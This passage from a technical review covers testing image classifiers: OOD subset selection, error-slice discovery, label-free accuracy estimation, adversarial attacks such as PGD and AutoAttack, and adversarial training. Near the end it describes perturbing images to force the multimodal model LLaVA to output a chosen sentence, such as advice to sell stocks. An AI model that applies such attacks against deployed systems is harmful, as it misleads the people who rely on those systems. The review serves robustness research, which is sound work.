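$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\big(\Phi^{-1}(b),\ \Phi^{-1}(a(s))\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j s_j = S$$

Here Φ⁻¹ puts the accuracies on the probit scale, and corr is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. No computer could try every subset of tens of thousands of images. OODSelect therefore lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and minimises

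$$\text{corr}\big(\Phi^{-1}(b),\ \Phi^{-1}(a(s))\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The added term grows when the search keeps too many or too few images, and λ sets the term's weight. The whole expression changes smoothly with s, so gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can lower its value.

The table gives results for models that the search did not use. The chest X-rays come from one hospital, and the models were trained on four other collections. The last column gives results for the images that the most models got wrong, using as many images as the subset contains.

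| OOD images | Correlation on all | Size of subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset | Correlation on the hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Animals at one camera-trap site | 0.89 | 1,000 of 6,122 | −0.77 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
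| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

For the chest X-rays, a graph elsewhere in the paper gives a correlation of 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on the 55,000. With either set of figures, the correlation turns negative on about three quarters of the set. In PACS, the correlation reaches −0.30, the level at which Salaudeen and colleagues stop calling a correlation weak, on only about 6% of the images, and the rank correlation on those images is positive. A few unusual models can change a Pearson correlation a lot, but they affect a rank correlation much less. The chest X-ray result still holds with rank correlation, and so does the hospital 4 result, though less strongly. The evidence from PACS and hospital 5 is poor.

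The "three quarters" figure is also easy to misread, because a correlation measures the direction of a trend and not its size. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, the models all succeed or all fail on each of 700, better models do better on 200, and better models do worse on 100. Dropping the 200 leaves 800 images with a strong negative correlation, although only 100 of them produce it. The X-ray result therefore means that the positive trend on the full set depends on about 16,000 images, not that a shortcut misleads the models on the other 55,000.

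### The charge of cherry-picking

The obvious objection to OODSelect is that its findings may only reflect chance. A search through 71,433 images will almost always find some on which the weaker models did well by luck.

Using separate models in the last step is the main defence against chance results, because lucky guesses by one set of models should not recur in another. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% for the reported correlations. Two versions of ResNet may make the same mistakes, so the researchers also repeated the test without splitting any architecture family between these groups. For the chest X-rays, the correlation changed in strength but stayed negative. Random subsets had roughly the same correlation as the full set unless they were very small, so using fewer images is not enough to reverse it.

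The hardest images differ from those that expose a shortcut. An image that every model gets wrong, which may be blurred beyond recognition or mislabeled, lowers all their scores equally and doesn't affect the correlation. An image exposes a shortcut when models that rely on the shortcut get it wrong and models that don't get it right, so it will often be moderately difficult. On the Camelyon17 subsets, every model scored above chance. At the camera-trap site, the selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rejected ones include bobcats centered in the frame in daylight. Unfamiliar appearance isn't a good substitute either. When Salaudeen and colleagues picked the images farthest from the training set in CLIP's vector space, the correlation was often positive.

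The controls do less to rule out wrong labels. If every label in a set of two-class images is wrong, a model that classifies 90% of the images correctly will score 10%, so better models will score lower, and new models will show the same trend. The hardest images probably include many mislabeled ones. The correlation on the hardest images was mostly near zero or positive, but it reached −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays and −0.51 on the 500 hardest images from hospital 5. Wrong labels or a shortcut could explain these negative correlations. Anyone using an OODSelect subset should first have an expert check a sample of its labels.

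The subsets are also specific to the models used to select them. When Salaudeen and colleagues ran CLIP-style models on the selected images without further training, the correlations were strongly positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the ID and OOD images may both be unfamiliar to such models, or both familiar.

OODSelect doesn't identify what the selected images have in common. For the X-rays, patient records helped only a little. One category of pleural condition (affecting the lining of the lungs) was present in 68% of the subset, compared with 61% overall. For the other sets, a language model proposed descriptions based on captions. At least one was implausible, as the model suggested "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, which consists of photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people.

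### Grouping errors by what the images show

Other methods start from the content of the images, which makes their results easier to act on. They look for what researchers call an error slice, a group of images that share a recognisable attribute and on which the classifier does much worse. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines the attribute by comparing images of the same class y with and without it:

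$$e(S_{y,\,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\,\neg\text{attr}})$$

where e is the error rate. For the collapsed lungs of the previous section, the attribute would be the absence of a chest tube.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, turned each image into a vector with a CLIP-style model and then sorted the images into groups by three things at once: the vector z, the true label y and the classifier's prediction ŷ. The groups are those that maximise

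$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where i runs over images and $S_j$ is membership of group j. A low γ favours groups that look alike, and a high γ favours groups with the same kind of error. To describe a group, Domino subtracts the average vector of its commonest class from the group's own average, and picks the phrase whose vector best matches what is left.

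To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known weak group. The groups were rare in training, exceptions to a shortcut the classifier had learned, or full of wrong labels. Domino found 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. In the photographs, its first choice of phrase named the group in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness. For exceptions to a shortcut, though, the much simpler method of sorting images by true label and predicted label did better. That makes sense, because a shortcut tends to produce one kind of error. A classifier that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest tubes will miss the cases without tubes, and sorting puts all those images together.

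Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give "a false sense of security" and advise continuing to use representative test sets.

Automatic grouping is also limited to the images in the test set. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a system in which a person directs the search. The user describes a group in words, and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. When a search stops turning up failures, the language model GPT-3 suggests new descriptions. The groups that users found had failure rates two to three times those of groups found by automatic clustering, and fine-tuning on the examples fixed the weaknesses on new images without lowering ID accuracy. But users can only test groups that they or GPT-3 can describe, and because they are looking for failures,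 the images they collect will not be a representative sample of the group.

Later methods differ mainly in where the description comes from. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER takes the difference between the average vectors of correctly and wrongly classified images in a class and retrieves sentences that match it. The multimodal framework draws on medical reports and patient records. *CB-SLICE* (2026) needs a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then uses them to predict the class, which most existing classifiers don't do. It finds the concepts behind the most errors and groups the misclassified images by how the model scored those concepts, so the explanation comes from the concepts the classifier itself used.

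All these searches can flag groups that have no real weakness. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of images wrong at random, and a tester sorts 1,000 images into 50 groups of 20. There is a 43% chance that at least one group will have six or more errors, an error rate of at least 30%, purely by chance. The remedy is to treat each flagged group as a guess and measure its error rate again on new images. *GH-ESD* (2025) builds this into its method by proposing hypotheses about weak groups and then testing them statistically. It also extends the search to models that locate or outline objects, where an error may involve only one of many objects in an image.

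### ImageNet-X

With enough labour, people can label the attributes directly. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, had trained annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical pictures of the same class, and mark which of 16 factors made it different. The factors include pose, background, lighting, texture, size and objects in the way. The typical pictures were those that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. Since pose and background differ in about 80% of images, the main analysis keeps only the factor closest to the annotator's written explanation. A model's weakness on a factor is then

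$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1 - \text{overall accuracy}}$$

An error ratio of 1 means that a model's error rate on images with a given factor is the same as its overall error rate. One vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios of 2.02 to 2.11 for unusual texture, hidden objects and unusual subtypes, such as a different breed of dog. It got about a third of those images wrong, compared with 16% overall. It did better on unusual poses than it did overall.

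Most models had the same weak points, whether they were trained on more data, without labels or with a technique meant to improve robustness. Larger training sets raised accuracy across the factors. Training on randomly altered images made models more robust to some factors and less robust to others. For example, changing the colours made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to colour and brightness but more sensitive to pose.

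Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well, so none of the 16 groups behaves like an OODSelect subset. But these are ordinary ImageNet images, on which shortcuts learned from the training set mostly still work. A shortcut may also involve a combination of factors, or a feature of a tissue slide that has no name. Label errors also account for some of the apparent weakness, because ImageNet's original labels are least accurate for the same factors on which the best models do worst.

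### Choosing which images to label

Every method described so far except AdaVision starts with labelled test images. A hospital may instead have 100,000 unlabelled scans and only enough of a radiologist's time to label 200, so it must choose which 200 to label.

A classifier's uncertainty is a useful guide to finding its errors. The simplest measure is the probability it gives to its chosen class, and another is how much its answer varies when random parts of the network are switched off. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) compared such measures with novelty, meaning how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. On small photographs and pictures of clothing, the correlation with error was 0.28 to 0.49 for uncertainty, depending on the measure and the type of correlation, and below 0.08 for novelty. This fits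 the difference between unfamiliar images and difficult ones, though both networks were small and the images simple. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) still rates uncertainty above novelty, but combines ambiguity with a measure of how atypical an image is.

Testing a classifier only on the images it is least sure about is a bad way to estimate its overall accuracy. If a classifier gets 5% of scans wrong, the 200 it is least sure about might include 80 errors, which would put its accuracy at 60% instead of 95%. A random sample of 200 would include about ten errors.

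*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of selecting 50 to 200 test inputs, using handwritten digits, road scenes, film reviews and Android apps. Methods that make the selected set as varied as possible gave the best estimates of accuracy, better than methods designed to estimate it. The type of distribution shift made no clear difference. However, the digit classifiers had fewer than 90,000 parameters, so the ranking may not hold for large models. Random sampling also gives an accuracy estimate that is correct on average over repeated samples for any classifier, which selecting for variety does not guarantee.

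Counting errors can also overstate how many distinct problems a search has found, because 50 errors may have a single cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped similar errors and checked the groups by retraining the classifier. For digit images, retraining on most of the errors in one group raised accuracy on the rest of that group by 67 percentage points, but on other groups by only 21.

The more serious problem is that shortcuts cause confident errors. A classifier that relies on the background may label a cow on a beach as a camel with high confidence, so a search for low-confidence images will miss it. Part of the budget should therefore go to a random sample, and part to groups where there is reason to expect failures, even if the classifier's confidence on them is high.

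### Estimating accuracy without any labels

Some methods estimate accuracy on new images without labelling them. One sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled ID images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those images. If 90% of the ID images are above the threshold but only 70% of the new images are, the estimated accuracy on the new images is 70%. Another method uses how often different models give the same answer, since models that agree more tend to be more accurate.

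*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 models. It scored each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if that correlation was above 0.7.

| OOD test set | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted small images) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
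| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Camera-trap animals | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Nine methods were effective on NICO++, where the shift is natural, and only four on ImageNet-C, where it is artificial. These results don't fully support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the methods work on artificial corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. The methods fail more consistently on subgroups tied to a shortcut. In a set of celebrity photographs where most blond people are women, models tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. A method based on confidence will then overestimate the models' accuracy on blond men, and two models with the same shortcut will agree on the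 wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues tested whether shortcuts were responsible by dividing PACS by type of object, which gives subgroups without a strong shortcut. Five of the methods then had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. This supports their explanation, but the comparison covers only one dataset. The worst group in the celebrity set also has only 180 images, so even the true accuracies there are uncertain. A high rank correlation shows only that a method can order models by accuracy, not that its estimate for any one model is close. For a subgroup where models may rely on a shortcut, a few dozen labelled images are safer evidence than any of these estimates.

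## Images altered by an attacker

An attacker can alter an image that a classifier labels correctly until the classifier gets it wrong, and the change can be too small to notice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers under attack, includes an ordinary network for comparison. That network labels 94.78% of the tiny CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none of them when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

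### Searching for a damaging change

Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its label. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for the change d that makes the loss as high as possible within a size limit ε:

$$\max_{d}\ L(f(x+d),\,y)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \lVert d\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The condition, called an ℓ∞ limit, means that no colour value may change by more than ε. The usual ε is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Some tests instead limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes (ℓ2) or the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1). Both limits can allow large changes to a few pixels.

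Nobody can try every permitted change. But an attacker who has the network can compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each colour value. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual search, which starts from a small random change and repeats

$$d_{t} = \text{clip}_{\epsilon}\Big(d_{t-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{d}\,L(f(x+d_{t-1}),y)\big)\Big)$$

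Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters an image in repeated steps. Each step moves every colour value by α in whichever direction raises the loss, then moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. "PGD-20" means PGD with 20 steps.

Such small changes can do so much damage because there are so many of them. A simple classifier might score a 224-by-224 image using a weighted sum of its 150,528 colour values, with weights of equal size. An attacker can choose the direction of each change so that all the effects on the score add up, whereas most of the effects of random changes cancel. The attacker's change moves the score about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as a typical random change of the same size.

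An attacker who sees only the classifier's outputs can try random changes and keep those that help, or run the gradient search on a similar model and hope the result also works on the target. Testers usually assume the attacker has full access to the classifier, which gives the attack the best chance of success. Whether this assumption is realistic depends on the threat model, which a later section covers.

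An attacker can make large changes to an image as long as people can still see what it shows. In 2017 Brown and colleagues designed a sticker that, when placed next to a banana, made a classifier label the banana as a toaster. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work that cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%, the level of random guessing, by shifting hue and saturation while keeping brightness the same. A tester can also turn an occluding mask into an attack by trying many shapes and positions on each image. When changes are visible, no simple limit on pixel values guarantees that the label still fits, so people have to check a sample of the altered images.

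### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted change the tester tried. If $T_i$ is the set of changes tried on image i, including no change at all, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{d\in T_i}\ \mathbf{1}[f(x_i+d)=y_i]$$

Suppose a classifier gets 100 images right, and two attacks each make it fail on 30 of them, with 10 images in common. Then 30 + 30 − 10 = 50 images fail under at least one attack, so robust accuracy on these images is 50%. Accuracy under each attack alone is 70%, so neither the average nor the lower of the two scores equals the robust accuracy. If the 100 images came from a test of 125 and the classifier got the other 25 wrong, robust accuracy on the whole test would be 50/125, or 40%.

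*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly both unaltered and under each of four attacks. Adding another attack can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the classifier's true robust accuracy, and a poor search for harmful alterations can make it misleadingly high.

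### Defences that failed against adapted attacks

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But the classifier still gets some altered images wrong, and an attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient and restoring it when checking whether the altered image is misclassified.

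Athalye and colleagues called this problem obfuscated gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on it. Attacks adapted to each defence defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways defences can cause the problem: they can include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding; add randomness, which makes the gradient noisy; or run the image through many rounds of computation, which makes the gradient vanish or explode.

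According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), one warning sign of gradient obfuscation is that attacks using only the classifier's outputs succeed where gradient attacks fail. This shouldn't happen if the gradients are sound, because the gradient attacker has more information. Researchers came to use a checklist of five such signs, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defence that passes may still obfuscate gradients.

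Designers then began to test their defences with their own adapted attacks, but these tests were often inadequate. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, each published with an attempt at such a test, and circumvented all of them. Readers of a robustness claim should therefore check who designed the attack and how hard they tried, because a designer who wants a defence to work may stop searching too soon.

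### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which makes testers less likely to rely on a weak attack by accident. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly after every attack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs, so it still works when the gradients are useless. The tester has no settings to choose. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in almost every case, often by more than ten points.

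RobustBench ranks models by this test. According to its software page, entries must not use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much. AutoAttack remains the usual standard. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) chose 17 of the classifiers it studied from RobustBench's highest-ranked models.

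But AutoAttack can't adapt to each new defence, so RobustBench also records the lowest score that any known attack has produced. The difference between the two scores matters for defences that add a component to an already robust model. The table shows robust accuracy for three such additions on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes that has a separate RobustBench list. MeanSparse simplifies a trained network's internal features, and a neural ODE block replaces some ordinary layers with the solution of a differential equation.

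| Addition | Model without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' best model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, an apparent gain turns into a small loss. The neural ODE result fell seven points when the attacker ran the search on the original model and used the altered images against the new one. Four published defences at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%.

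### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is to train on the attacks. For each batch of training images, the developer runs a search like PGD against the current network, then updates the network to classify the altered images correctly. If θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert d\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_{\theta}(x+d),\,y)\Big]$$

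Training on attacked images takes much more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this in forward passes, meaning runs of an image through the network. An ordinary training step takes about three. With a ten-step attack, the search takes 21 and the update another six, so the whole step takes about nine times as much computation.

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, adversarial training raised the score from 44.04% for a well-known 2018 model to 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models. On unaltered images, the 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, and 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any design. The 8.5-point gap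 is the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, though other teams trained the ordinary networks using their own methods.

### The projected limit on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation could finish the job. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures from image generators of varying quality. They measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images that is zero when the two have matching statistics. One of their fits for the loss under attack is

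$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated (ε is not the attacker's limit here). The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but the last doesn't. Even if both were unlimited in size and the generated images were perfect, a loss of E would remain, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

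According to the fit, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same computation, a network less than a third of the size, trained on more images, scored 71.59%, compared with the record-holder's 70.69%. The fit also predicted the losses of networks trained with two generators that the researchers had not used to estimate its constants.

The plateau is much less certain, because it is extrapolated far beyond the 73.71% scored by the best network in the study. By the same extrapolation, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This estimate assumes that training methods stay the same, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that better methods are needed.

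The researchers then had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 altered test images that their best network got wrong. The people averaged about 64% accuracy, compared with about 89% on the unaltered versions. If they classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the projected plateau.

Some altered images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for example when a horse had been altered to look like another animal. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

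This is good evidence that a limit on pixel changes doesn't always protect the label, but weaker evidence for a ceiling at exactly 90%. The people also got about 11% of the unaltered versions wrong, which would account for roughly three of their 9.5 points of error. The number of invalid images also depends on the network under attack, since the search is designed to fool that network rather than people. Fooling a more robust network might require changes that confuse people more often. The sample was also small, with three researchers looking at pictures 32 pixels wide.

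### ImageNet

Larger models and training sets have also helped on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by running most of it on small versions of the images with a weak attack of one or two steps, then a short stage on larger images with three steps. The table shows vision transformers of two sizes, ViT-L and the larger ViT-H. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20 with a limit of 4/255.

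| Network | Largest training set | Images processed in the first stage | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
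| ViT-L | LAION, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The larger network did no better on ImageNet alone, but gained two points with ten times as many training images. With the amount of training held fixed, the extra images improved ViT-L by only 1.1 points, and training for longer added another 2.2. Wang and colleagues stress the diversity of the larger sets, but most of the 13-point rise from the first row to the last came when data, training time and model size grew together. Their largest model, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% on unaltered images. The previous best robust accuracy was 59.6%.

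That result is from January 2024 but is still well above 62.12%, the score of the top ImageNet model in the RobustBench data that Bunzel analysed in July 2026. That model also uses MeanSparse, so an adapted attack might lower its score. The data had no entries newer than 2024, so the rankings are a poor guide to what the latest models could achieve.

### CLIP and multimodal models

The web-scale training that made CLIP good at classifying sketches does not protect it from these attacks. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked several versions of CLIP with the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack, using 1,000 images from each test set and limiting the perturbation to 4/255. Two of these versions, TeCoA and FARE, are OpenAI's CLIP after brief adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. A third, ΔCLIP, was trained adversarially from the start on more than a billion web images.

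| Model | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-A, unaltered | ObjectNet, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% | 71.7% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% | 39.6% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 43.9% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% | 63.3% |

TeCoA gained 42.5 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet and lost only a little accuracy on the unaltered images. On unaltered ImageNet-A images, however, it lost about 50 points. This fits the pattern of large pretrained models losing robustness when fine-tuned on a narrow dataset. ΔCLIP avoids much of this loss. It scored lower than OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet-A, possibly because of its training data, since an ordinary CLIP model trained on LAION scored about the same as ΔCLIP, at 46.5%.

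ΔCLIP's robustness also varies a lot by subject. Under attack, it classified 88.0% of car pictures correctly but only 5.0% of satellite images, down from 37.8% without an attack. An ImageNet score is therefore a poor guide to how the model would perform under attack on a different task.

Multimodal models that use CLIP to process images can inherit its weakness. When the same researchers attacked LLaVA with a limit of 4/255, its score on a standard set of questions about images fell from 71.5% to 0.3%. With ΔCLIP in place of ordinary CLIP, the score fell from 74.8% to 59.6%. They also tried to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence they had chosen, such as advice to sell stocks. This worked every time with ordinary CLIP and never with the robust versions at that limit. LLaVA is several generations old, so these figures don't measure the weaknesses of current multimodal models.

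### Attacks that training did not include

A network may resist the attack it was trained on but fail against another, and *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) gives this as a reason to test with several attacks. Scale also seems to help against attacks not used in training. The billion-parameter ImageNet model was trained only with an ℓ∞ limit, but its robust accuracy was 70.4% under an ℓ2 limit and 46.7% under an ℓ1 limit. The previous bests for models trained the same way were 56.2% and 33.8%.

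A network's architecture also affects its robustness. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the first layer of their networks, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a short series of convolutions. This improved robustness to the attack used in training, and even more so to other attacks.

All these attacks change pixel values by limited amounts. Kaufmann and colleagues built ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen adversaries") to test a wider range. It has eighteen attacks that a tester can optimise against a given model, including ones that overlay patterns like wood grain, add snow or imitate a kaleidoscope. They found that the usual robustness scores do not capture how well a model resists such attacks, and that some other training strategies did better than standard adversarial training. Similarly, the fine-tuning on coloured masks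 described earlier helped much less when the colours changed. A developer who has trained against one attack should reserve others for testing.

### Adversarial examples and errors on noisy images

Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that we should expect adversarial examples from any classifier that makes some errors on noisy images, even though these examples can look like a defect separate from its ordinary mistakes.

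Add random noise to an image, with a standard deviation of σ for each colour value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the image, the nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function from earlier. Take an ImageNet picture with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × 388, or about 39, so an attacker needs a change less than a hundredth of that size. The noise is long but mostly points in harmless directions, while the attacker can head straight for the boundary.

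Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distances fairly well for real networks, even though their boundaries aren't flat. They also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within the distance d of an error. This limit applies however the errors are arranged, so the classifier has to make fewer errors to move them further away.

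Testing on noisy images is therefore a simple way to check a new defence. If the defence is supposed to have pushed errors further from the original images but the error rate on noisy images hasn't fallen, the attack used to test it was probably too weak. Ford and colleagues reported that several defences that had already failed against stronger attacks didn't reduce errors on noisy images. They recommended that people who propose defences also report results on test sets like ImageNet-C.

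Noise tests can't replace the attack. In the flat case with σ = 0.1, an error at a distance of 0.5 would show up in about one noisy copy in 3.5 million, and an error at a distance of 1 would show up in fewer than one in 10²². No tester could find the error at a distance of 1 by sampling, but a gradient search might find it in a few steps.

The argument also applies only to random noise and small changes. Ford and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training made networks worse on fog and reduced contrast. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to attacks is a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. A developer who expects both attackers and new cameras has to test for each separately.

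## How many test images are needed, and what label errors do to the result

A developer who tests separately for new cameras, odd backgrounds and attacks has to divide a limited number of labelled images among these tests. For a rare condition, 300 well-chosen images can be far more informative than 50,000 random ones.

Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a road sign half covered by snow, and a classifier gets half of those images wrong. A random test set of 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set, will contain about five such signs, and the classifier will fail on two or three. The weakness lowers overall accuracy by 1/10,000 × 50%, or 0.005 percentage points. If the classifier scores about 85%, chance alone can move its measured accuracy by 0.3 points either way, about 60 times as much.

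If a tester deliberately collects 300 images of snow-covered signs, the classifier will fail on about 150 of them, and the tester can estimate the 50% error rate to within about six percentage points. Finding 300 such images by random sampling would take about three million images. The large random set is still better for measuring overall accuracy, and the targeted set can't show how often snow covers a sign.

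### The binomial interval

If the test images are independent draws from one source, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. For n images and an observed error rate $\hat{p}$, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p}$ = 0.5 and n = 300, this gives 50% ± 5.7 points. Solving for n gives the number of images needed for a chosen precision:

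| Precision wanted | Images if the error rate is 50% | Images if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ± 5 points | 380 | 140 |
| ± 3 points | 1,070 | 380 |
| ± 1 point | 9,600 | 3,460 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many images. The images also have to be independent, so 300 frames from one video of one sign don't count as 300 images.

The formula breaks down when errors are few. Three errors in 60 images give an interval from −0.5% to 10.5%, and no errors give an interval of zero width, as if the classifier were certainly perfect. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend the Wilson interval instead:

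$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right), \qquad z = 1.96$$

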